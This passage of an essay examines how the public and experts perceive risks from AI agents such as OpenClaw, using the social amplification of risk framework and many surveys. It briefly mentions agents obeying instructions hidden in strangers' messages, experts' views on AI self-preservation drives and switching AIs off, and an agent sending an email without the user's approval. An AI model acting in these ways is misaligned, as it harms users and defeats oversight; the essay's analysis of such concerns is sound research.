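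Deeply held values could also lead people to overlook risks. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) attributes some attenuation of concern to threats to such values. Agents appeal to people who value free time, productivity and independence from large staffs, and many people admire early adopters of new technology. But the same societies also value privacy and personal responsibility, which agents can threaten, so values alone do not determine whether people will overlook the harm.

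The marginal category fits bystanders only loosely. The gym customer who lost a waiting-list place to somebody else's agent is hardly at the edge of society, but had no say over the agent's permissions. The category of hazards that threaten institutions and ways of life fits the wider worries about AI better than it fits an agent that sorts email.

Cantor and colleagues studied the American opioid crisis and found that public responses stayed muted before 2011 even as the warning signals grew. They concluded that the social amplification of risk framework gives too little weight to economic incentives, according to a summary by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues. This gap matters for AI agents because the companies with the best records of agent failures also sell the agents.

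One would expect a lack of complaints if the harm agents did were invisible, but also if they did very little harm, so the lack of complaints does not establish that agents do hidden harm. Only an independent check, such as an audit of what a sample of agents did, can show which is the case.

### The test on 128 events

The main empirical test is *The social amplification of risk* (Renn et al., 1992), which covers 128 hazard events in the United States, ranging from natural disasters and rare catastrophes to toxic substances and common causes of death. The researchers counted press reports on each event in the news database Nexis. Panels of students and experts judged the physical consequences, the perceived risk, the likely public response and the wider social and economic impact. The researchers could then test whether deaths and damage alone predicted the impact, or whether including press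 coverage and perceived risk improved the prediction.

The researchers concluded that social processes, including coverage and perception, were about as important as the physical consequences in determining an event's full impact. But the volume of coverage was roughly proportional to the physical harm, and *Social amplification of risk*, an earlier report on the same events, found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the hazard.

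The number of people exposed to a hazard also affected perceived risk, and the potential for groups to mobilise, more than the number killed or injured. Signs of incompetent management, and the blame that followed, seemed particularly important to public concern too. If these findings apply to AI agents, a flaw that leaves a million mailboxes open could cause more alarm than a handful of actual thefts.

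The evidence is weaker than the number of events suggests. The count of press reports came from Nexis, but much of the other data, including the social impacts, came from people's judgments. If the panels believed that frightening accidents have large consequences, their answers would link fear to impact whether or not sales fell or laws changed. The same research group studied six events in depth, most of them involving radiation, and found that heavy, sustained coverage did not always produce large secondary effects. Whether it did seemed to depend largely on trust.

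A British case suggests that media coverage of a hazard can lower perceived benefit for longer than it raises perceived risk. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food. As media attention to the food's risks grew, people saw more risk and less benefit. Perceived risk fell again as coverage declined, but perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year. A survey taken months after a scandal about AI agents could therefore miss part of the effect if it asked only about danger.

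### Social media and generative AI

The 1988 framework assumed that newspapers and broadcasters would carry most of the news about risk. On social media, anyone who receives a message can immediately publish a new version, and the platform's algorithms determine who sees it. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues point out that platforms profit from outrage, and that stories which inspire fear, disgust or surprise spread further. They also question whether amplification is still "social" when software selects so much of what people see.

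Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave participants balanced information about a topic and had each one pass a message about it to the next. The messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, especially when people dreaded the topic. Showing people the original information again did not undo the effect, although those who knew more about the subject were less susceptible.

Social media can dampen concern about a hazard as well as amplify it. Hopfer and colleagues examined tweets about face masks in *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception* and found both effects at the same time, among different audiences. Similarly, programmers who share what their agents built overnight could lower concern among one group of readers in the same week that security researchers who share screenshots of attacks raise it among another.

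*Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested the framework on generative AI. Its 491 participants, most recruited through a Chinese research platform, read about a chatbot for health questions. Some texts emphasised convenience and practical value, while others emphasised wrong answers, missed warning signs and overreliance. The texts also described the chatbot as either a medical specialist or a general assistant, and reported that an earlier user had found it better or worse than expected.

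Participants who read about the dangers judged the chatbot to be considerably riskier. The text's emphasis explained about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the other factors did not. On average, though, it did not change participants' attitude towards using the chatbot or their intention to use it. The specialist label and the earlier user's verdict affected perceived risk, attitude and intention. Attitudes were most favourable among people who had read about the dangers and then learned that the chatbot was a specialist that had exceeded expectations.

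Liu and Zhang had no group that read a neutral text, so they cannot tell whether the warning raised perceived risk or the praise lowered it. The participants did not use the chatbot, which was not an agent. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who come to see more risk in an agent will stop using it.

### Can the framework be wrong?

Critics object that the framework explains very little because it would fit the opposite outcome equally well. If alarm follows a minor accident, that counts as amplification. If a serious warning leads to nothing, that counts as attenuation, and if one group panics while another is unconcerned, that counts as both.

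The defenders concede much of this. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal "fledgling" and left open whether it would prove able to predict anything. The 2022 restatement describes it as a framework for organising evidence and exploring hypotheses, not as a predictive theory. That is reasonable, but it means that calling the enthusiasm for OpenClaw "attenuation" after the fact only labels it. The narrower claims, for example that signal value matters more than the size of the loss, are worth using because they can still turn out false.

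Another objection is that the word "amplification" seems to presume a correct level of concern that the public then exceeds. The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that the framework treats the experts' assessment as objective and everything after it as distortion. *It was titanic*, a commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, argues that it has never been clear whether the media coverage or the risk itself is being amplified.

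In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society distorts. They argued that amplification can correct a technical assessment that leaves out lost trust, unfairness and economic damage. They also noted that experts filter information themselves. In 1984, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on residues of the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food and groundwater, where public concern was strongest, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Still, they open with a puzzle about risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts", so their starting point remains the experts' assessment.

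Later defenders, such as Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett, would drop that starting point and study how groups form views of a risk that other groups dispute. This approach suits AI agents well because there is no agreed count of losses to judge concern against. Researchers can record whether concern rises or falls within a group, and whether it changes differently among users, non-users and security researchers, without first deciding which group is right.

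### What should raise concern about agents

The following predictions apply the framework's narrower claims to agents. They assume that each event receives some coverage. "Concern" means how risky people judge agents to be.

| Event | Expected concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does serious harm in a way its maker had ruled out | Rises | The maker seems not to understand its product |
| Researchers find that a flaw left a million mailboxes open, with few known thefts | Rises | Many people were exposed |
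| Staff resign and accuse their company of hiding the dangers | Rises, most where trust is already low | The managers seem dishonest |
| Agents misfile messages or waste small sums in many separate accounts | Stays low | Losses are scattered and often unnoticed |
| An agent pays a forged invoice | Stays low | It looks like ordinary fraud |
| A user grants full access against clear advice and loses their mail | Stays low | The blame falls on the user |

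A fair test would have people rate the signal value of each event before anyone knows how the public reacted. Researchers would then compare surveys from before and after events with similar amounts of coverage. Coverage must be similar because journalists prefer surprising stories, so signal value and coverage usually rise together. If concern followed the total money or mail lost, and a surprising failure raised it no more than a familiar one of the same size, the claim about signal value would be wrong for agents.

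Concern should also rise less among regular users than among non-users, because long use without incident is reassuring, as it is with driving. An equal rise in both groups would count against this prediction. If the Swiss cheese case is a good guide, a scandal at one company should also make people warier of its competitors' agents. If people switched to a rival instead, they would be treating the failure as one company's mistake rather than a sign of trouble with the technology.

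Behaviour needs to be measured separately from concern. In the framework, concern leads to action, but Liu and Zhang's participants saw more danger without becoming less willing to use the chatbot. The spread of OpenClaw and the warnings of autumn 2026 allow a rough check on both concern and behaviour. If people repeatedly grew more worried after alarming events but kept granting agents the same permissions, the framework would fail at the step from concern to action.

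## Surveys comparing the public with AI experts

Surveys about AI in general usually find the public more worried than the experts, the reverse of the pattern with OpenClaw. The patterns differ partly because these surveys rarely include security researchers. Their experts are either people who build and study AI, who are mostly optimistic, or people who study its dangers, who are less optimistic.

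### Americans and AI experts in 2024

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combines two surveys Pew ran in the second half of 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and the other of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew counted people as experts if they had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 and confirmed that their work related to AI. The group therefore includes AI developers, university researchers, ethicists and speakers at trade events.

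| Answer | US adults (%) | AI experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |
| More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24 | 76 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56 | 25 |
| ... about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
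| ... about people getting inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
| ... about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

The public and the experts differ most in their overall feelings about AI and in what they expect for themselves. The gap varies across particular harms. The public was more than twice as likely as the experts to be highly concerned about job loss, but the experts were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information, and the two groups were equally concerned about bias. Just over half of each group wanted more control over AI's role in their own lives, and both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts recognise many of the same harms as the public, so their optimism can't come simply from overlooking the dangers. They also expect benefits that most of the public does not.

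AI researchers' own position probably matters too, since they chose to work with the technology and earn a living from it. A cashier who loses a job to AI did not choose that risk, and about three-quarters of both the experts and the public expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers. Starr's distinction between voluntary and imposed risks fits this difference well.

Experts also differed by employer, much as industrial and university toxicologists did in the 1990s. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

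### More use without more enthusiasm

By 2026 many more Americans were using AI, but their opinion of it had not improved. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew report based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day. The share of users was 33% in 2024, although Pew worded the question slightly differently then and asked only people who had heard of chatbots.

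Only 16% of adults in the same survey expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one and 31% an equal mix. They were a little more hopeful about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Most (71%) thought that the growing use of AI would make their personal information less secure, a concern that applies directly to AI agents that need access to a user's email.

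In June 2026, 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and just 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since, so chatbot use grew sharply after 2024 while about half the country was more concerned than excited. The public did become more pessimistic about work, with 71% now expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

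Many people use chatbots without being enthusiastic about AI. In February, 49% reported using them, but in June only 9% were mainly excited about AI. Even if all of that 9% used chatbots, they would make up less than a fifth of users, so most users must either be worried or have mixed feelings. Young adults, who stand out for their use of AI, are also the age group most likely to expect it to harm society (48% of those under 30, against 37% of those aged 50 and over).

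People can welcome AI's help and worry about its effects without contradicting themselves. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, said the public is willing to let AI handle daily chores but has lasting worries about what AI will do to society. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of all adults, or about six in ten users, said chatbots made them more productive, and only 5% of adults said chatbots made them less productive. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and some of them presumably have little choice. The number of people who install an agent is therefore poor evidence of how many are enthusiastic about AI.

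### Seventy-one uses of AI

When asked about "AI in daily life", an expert may think of medical scans while a member of the public thinks of fake videos. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* by giving 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts the same 71 scenarios, on subjects that included healthcare, work, inequality, art and warfare. The study appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

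The study follows the psychometric paradigm, but with four ratings per scenario rather than nine. Participants rated how likely each scenario was to happen, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall (its "value"). On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them.

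The size of the disagreement depended on the scenario. Experts' ratings were close to laypeople's for AI that diagnoses illness and for the criminal use of AI, so they could agree about a use both might welcome as well as one nobody wants. They disagreed more about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. In both of those scenarios, AI would have authority over people who may have had no say in adopting it.

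Brauner and colleagues also wanted to know how each group gets from risk and benefit to an overall verdict. For this they used regression, which looks for the formula that best predicts one rating from others:

value = constant + (*a* × risk) + (*b* × benefit)

The weight *a* is the change in value that goes with one extra point of risk when benefit stays the same, and *b* is the change that goes with one extra point of benefit when risk stays the same. Normally *a* is negative and *b* is positive. Their relative size matters most. A group with an *a* close to zero and a large *b* will approve of risky applications if they are useful enough.

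In their judgments, the experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did.

The public and experts can give a scenario the same risk and benefit scores and still reach opposite conclusions if they weight risk differently. In a hypothetical example, both groups score a scenario at 60 for risk and 50 for benefit, and both give benefit a weight of 0.6. If the public's weight for risk is −0.6, the scenario gets −36 + 30 = −6, and the public is mildly against it. If the experts' weight for risk is −0.3, it gets −18 + 30 = +12, and they are in favour.

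If the weights reflect how much each group cares about risk, as they seem to, better information would close only part of the gap. An AI company could persuade the public to accept its estimate of a risk, and people might still object because they care more about a risk of that size than the company does. Slovic's group had found a similar obstacle in the dispute over nuclear power.

Regression cannot prove that people did any weighing, though. The affect heuristic could produce similar weights even if nobody had compared risks with benefits.

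### Experts who expect a catastrophe

Experts who work on the risks of AI are much more pessimistic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the judgments of 272 of them, including staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, government policymakers, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. They judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures to address them.

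*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study conducted in three rounds in late 2025. Experts answered the same questions in each round and could revise their answers after learning what the others thought. For each risk, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information.

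In these experts' estimates, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage, so a "10% chance of catastrophe" includes events far less severe than human extinction.

The 18 risks also cannot be added together, because the areas overlap heavily. A single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count under dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and perhaps security vulnerabilities. Treating the risks as independent, with exactly a 10% chance each, would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but would ignore this overlap.

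The published percentages are also averages, so a worried minority can raise them a lot. If 80 experts out of 100 put a risk at 2% and the other 20 put it at 45%, the average is almost 11%, even though most of them think the danger is small.

Even so, the experts did not think ordinary precautions would be enough. They repeated the exercise assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. All 24 areas stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

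The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks, and placed most of the responsibility for dealing with them on governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert compared this with social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but the platforms are the best place to intervene. By the same reasoning, the company that chooses an AI agent's default settings has a greater duty than the user who accepts them.

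### Why AI experts disagree with each other

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the source of such disagreements by surveying 111 AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most were academics, with smaller numbers from industry and from AI safety research. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the averages for four of them:

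| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The third row is surprising because safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than the others to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, but differed far more on whether people could switch such a system off. This suggests the disagreement is less about future AI's goals than about whether anyone will be able to stop it, although the survey included at most about ten safety researchers, so their averages are unreliable.

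Field describes two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. "Agent" here means a future system with its own goals, not an assistant that sorts email.

Field's proposed explanation is that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Participants rated their familiarity with several of its concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

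People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the whole subject is fanciful.

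Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, two other warnings about technology, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed in any group. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a good introduction might change opinions at least modestly, but people learn little about a field from five minutes of reading.

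The safety researchers also had gaps, knowing somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine learning, especially its harder concepts. Each group of AI experts was therefore less familiar with part of what the other knew.

### Airline safety and the factor of 4,000

In a survey of 933 Australians about how safe AI should be, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares this standard with forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, is also the corresponding author of the Delphi paper, so the two studies are not wholly independent.

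The article doesn't explain how it arrived at the factor of 4,000, but most of the calculation can be worked out from its other figures. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year from AI. This matches the article's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, with about 330 people on each. The 600,000 is an expected value, not a count of actual deaths. It is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill, spread over the years in which it might happen.

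The lowest estimate Noetel cites is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Over those 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. For a 2% chance of catastrophe to produce the same expected number of deaths, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people on average. That would be the average if, for instance, four-fifths of the possible catastrophes killed a tenth of humanity and the rest killed everyone.

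The result depends heavily on that mixture. The same 2% would make AI about 1,400 times as deadly as flying if every catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, and about 14,000 times as deadly if every one killed everybody. Noetel also gives a factor of 30,000 based on AI experts' estimates, which implies 4.5 million deaths a year.

The calculation treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equal to a steady loss of life. Many people would not, and the forecasters themselves see a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens. The calculation also compares decades of recorded airline crashes with a forecast. The 2% is a judgment about something that has never happened, even if the people who made it have done well in forecasting tournaments.

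The comparison also depends on the denominator. Noetel compares total deaths per year, but the familiar measure of airline safety is the risk per flight, about one in 30 million. If a billion people each used AI once a day, 600,000 deaths a year would be about one death for every 600,000 uses. That is about 50 times the risk of a flight, far less than 4,000 times.

None of this makes the public's wish unreasonable. In the survey, 80% of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and half would refuse even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe. The factor of 4,000 dramatises how far some forecasts are from that wish, but it is not a suitable estimate of the danger of an AI agent that reads email.

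### Different expectations of what AI will do

Experts and the public may also disagree because they have different ideas of what AI can do. In Pew's 2024 surveys, the experts were more likely than the public to think that AI could already outperform people at many tasks, including customer service and loan decisions. On driving, 51% of the experts but only 19% of the public thought AI would do better than people who drive for a living. This probably explains why more of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers (62%, against 33% of the public), even though the public was more pessimistic about jobs overall.

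Experts also expect wider use of AI than the public does. They forecast that 30% of US adults would use an AI companion every day by 2040, while the public forecast 20%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Someone who thinks AI will soon make great discoveries has more to hope for than someone who expects a better search engine, and more to fear if the system escapes control. This may be why enthusiasts and safety researchers at the same company can sound more like each other than like the public. The public's worries about jobs, human contact and personal data don't depend on AI making great discoveries.

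### Who answered, and what they were asked

The experts in Pew Research Center's survey had all chosen to present or publish work on AI, and people who dislike the technology are less likely to make a career of it. Pew's first invitations drew so few responses that it rewrote them and added a $25 gift card. In the end, 1,013 of the 7,933 people it emailed responded, or about 13%.

The gap in enthusiasm is still too large to be explained by missing replies. Among the experts who answered, 47% were more excited than concerned. For the whole list of experts to match the public's 11%, the share among those who didn't answer would have to be only about 6%. The balance of men and women doesn't explain the gap either. Among the experts, 30% of women were more excited than concerned, compared with 53% of men, and the overall figure implies that roughly three-quarters of respondents were men. With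 equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 42%, still nearly four times the public's.

In the Delphi survey, selection probably worked in the opposite direction, because the researchers sought experts in AI risk, and people who think the risks are trivial seldom specialise in them. Field's survey may have the same bias, since only about 10% of the experts emailed replied, and those interested in safety had more reason to do so. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the work.

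Samples of the public have their own weaknesses. Of the panel members Pew invited in August 2024, 91% took part, but the response rate falls to 3% counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew adjusts the results to match the population in age, education, party and other respects. It could not do this for the experts because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans online in late 2025, partly to reach people who do not use AI. A sample that large allows comparisons between states but does not correct for badly worded questions.

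Question wording could explain much of the apparent conflict between optimistic and alarmed experts. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. An AI developer who sees a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of curing most diseases could honestly choose "more excited". The same developer would count as alarmed in the Delphi survey, in which respondents estimated only the probability of harm.

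The answer options also affect the results. The Australian survey made people choose, and 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little, while 26% worried that it would regulate too much. Pew let people say they were unsure, and about 16% of US adults did, while roughly six in ten worried about too little regulation. The countries differ too, but some of the Australian majority may have had no firm opinion. The aviation question has a similar weakness, since few people would choose AI that is less safe than a plane unless they were told the trade-offs of making it safer.

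Security researchers, the group that has warned most loudly about AI agents, are almost absent from these surveys. Pew's sample included only experts who had presented or published at one of 21 conferences, none of which focused on computer security.

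## What people say they would let an agent do

Someone who expects AI to harm society may still want it to book a flight. Surveys about AI in general therefore reveal little about what people would let an agent do, and some researchers now ask about particular tasks instead. The answers depend largely on whether the agent advises or acts, and on who decides that it should act.

### Forty-five tasks

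*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. Each participant rated one randomly chosen task from each area, saying how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

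Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of the ratings and none of it in 16%. They wanted the most automation for travel (an average rating of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Participants were split on personal finance, with 19% wanting no automation and 17% wanting full automation.

Wheeler and colleagues then used regression to see which other answers were associated with wanting more automation. Trust in the agent had the strongest association, with each extra point on a five-point scale linked to 0.47 points more automation when the other answers were held constant. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task (0.16 points) or expected to save money (0.07 for each point on that scale). They wanted less if they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling.

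General attitude to AI and concern about privacy had almost no relationship with the answers once the other factors were held constant. This fits the finding that many Americans use AI while worrying about it. But trust was one of those factors, and people who fear for their data may trust the agent less for that reason. If so, concern about privacy does affect the answers, but its effect appears in the regression as an effect of trust. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who are tired of a chore may be more willing to trust whatever will do it for them.

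The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62% viewed it positively, and more than half used chatbots or similar systems every day. In a larger summer survey, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, only 27% of US adults used AI daily.

### Keeping the final say

Participants who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, about two-thirds included a request for help or suggestions, 48% included a request for the AI to carry out the task, and about a quarter included both. Wheeler and colleagues interpret these answers as a wish for "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps authority over important steps. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before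 confirming any appointment".

Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision, so the evidence that people want this control is weaker than the examples suggest. But the question did not mention approval, and some people may have assumed they could stop the agent. Participants trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI alone (3.43 versus 3.02 out of 5).

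Surveys get much clearer answers when they ask directly about the final decision. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) likewise found people open to AI doing various medical and administrative tasks, but mostly unwilling to let it work without human oversight. In these cases, an institution would use AI to make decisions about the respondent. People may be more lenient with an agent that works for them.

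### Twenty students and an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had people use a real agent before asking what they wanted from it. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, a US university, each spent about 45 minutes on a session that included five tasks with OpenClaw. They worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5, and the averages included these:

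| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out because a mistake in the assignment check could have done a student more harm. In that check, though, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before handing it in. The email went to someone else, and nobody could take it back. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control more because an action reaches someone else and can't be undone than because the stakes are high. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study cannot show which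 difference was responsible.

All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users accept that the agent did the work competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. Eight students had a milder reaction in the scheduling task, where they were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder.

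The email also received the lowest rating for success, so regret about authorisation is hard to separate from disappointment with the work. The researchers had also asked after each task what was most confusing or risky about it, which encourages people to find fault.

One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or leave out. The instruction, as ordinarily read, gave the agent permission to send. The student realized they wanted a final check only after the email had gone, too late for a permission prompt to help.

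### Sixty-eight per cent use an agent every week

A survey by SEON, which sells fraud prevention, suggests that agents are far more common. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% of the 2,026 US adults surveyed use an AI agent for a personal task at least weekly. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to make a purchase they had requested, and only 15% would share financial information with one.

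SEON gains if businesses worry about agents and fraud, and its chief executive promoted its products alongside the results, which is a reason for caution about its choice of questions. A bigger problem is that it is unclear what respondents understood by "agent", which Bacudo does not define. In Pew's February survey, only 49% of adults used chatbots at all, so it is hard to believe that 68% used something more advanced every week nine months later. Many respondents probably counted ChatGPT or a voice assistant. About a third of SEON's respondents would share no information with an agent, which would rule out nearly everything a personal agent does.

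An independent survey a year earlier defined the term. For Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 US adults from its randomly recruited panel. Respondents first read that AI agents can make decisions and take actions based on a person's goals, for example by moving money to prevent an overdraft. Just 1% said they had used such an agent in financial services, and 29% were unsure. Even among the 1%, most described ordinary automation, such as automatic transfers. The survey shows how easily people mistake other software for an agent, but it does not refute SEON's figure, because it covered only finance and predates the spread of OpenClaw.

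Consumer Reports also asked about five things an agent might do without needing approval each time, and between 56% and 74% of people were uncomfortable with each. Only about 15% were comfortable with the least popular, which was applying for a loan or credit card when the agent decides that its user might need more credit. Yet in PYMNTS's *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves* (2026), 49% would let an agent apply for credit, and 63% would let it compare offers. The surveys differ in date and method, but much of the gap may come from who decides that the user needs credit.

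Naming a familiar company also changes the answers. In a survey by Visa, only 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% would trust Visa to manage an agent's transactions (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). Visa has an obvious interest in that result, but people may reasonably care who will refund them. When Consumer Reports asked what would make people more comfortable with agents that make financial decisions, a guarantee of full reimbursement was about as popular (44%) as approving each action (45%). Some people may want to approve actions mainly to avoid losing money, and a refund would serve them just as well, though it wouldn't undo other kinds of harm, such as an embarrassing email.

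### Competence mistaken for safety

People who trust an agent's competence may also see less risk in it. Reani, He and Bao (2026) explored this link in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, using a chatbot that recommended investments to 1,256 people, most of them Americans. Each participant saw one of eight versions at random. The versions varied the chatbot's picture (a human or a computer), its name (David or a code) and its way of communicating (friendly or machine-like). Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how far they trusted its competence and its goodwill, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

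People who found the chatbot more human also tended to trust its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in its advice. Reani and colleagues conclude from this that human-likeness indirectly reduces perceived risk, especially among people who know little about finance.

The experiment does not establish that this chain is causal. Randomly varying the chatbot's design slightly changed how human it seemed but had no detectable effect on trust. The link between trust and risk is only a weak correlation (−0.12). Causation could also run the other way, since someone who already considers an investment safe has a reason to think well of the adviser who recommends it.

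People who found the chatbot more human did not see less risk overall. In the regressions, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.22 points more trust in competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk. The product of the two is an indirect reduction of 0.07 points. But human-likeness was also directly associated with 0.15 points more perceived risk, so the total was an increase of about 0.08.

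A plausible hypothesis is that people treat an agent's competence as a sign of safety. A user who has seen an agent write excellent replies may assume that it would also ignore an instruction hidden in a stranger's message, whereas a security researcher would judge the two abilities separately.

### Is this enthusiasm?

The students rated OpenClaw's potential for ordinary users 4.70 out of 5 and its ability to save time 4.30, and none refused to use it again. But 18 of the 20 thought it riskier than a normal chatbot, and nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

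Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay each month for an automated version of a task. The median was $5, and about 30% of answers were $0. People can like a service and still expect it to be free, but these answers hardly suggest that the public is eager to let agents handle its affairs.

Many people who use AI regularly also worry about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, almost the same as the 50% among all adults. Nearly a third of employed adults said their job required them to use it. Daily users also overestimated their knowledge of AI. While 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, on average they correctly judged only 49% of 12 statements about it as accurate or inaccurate, about the 50% expected from random guessing.

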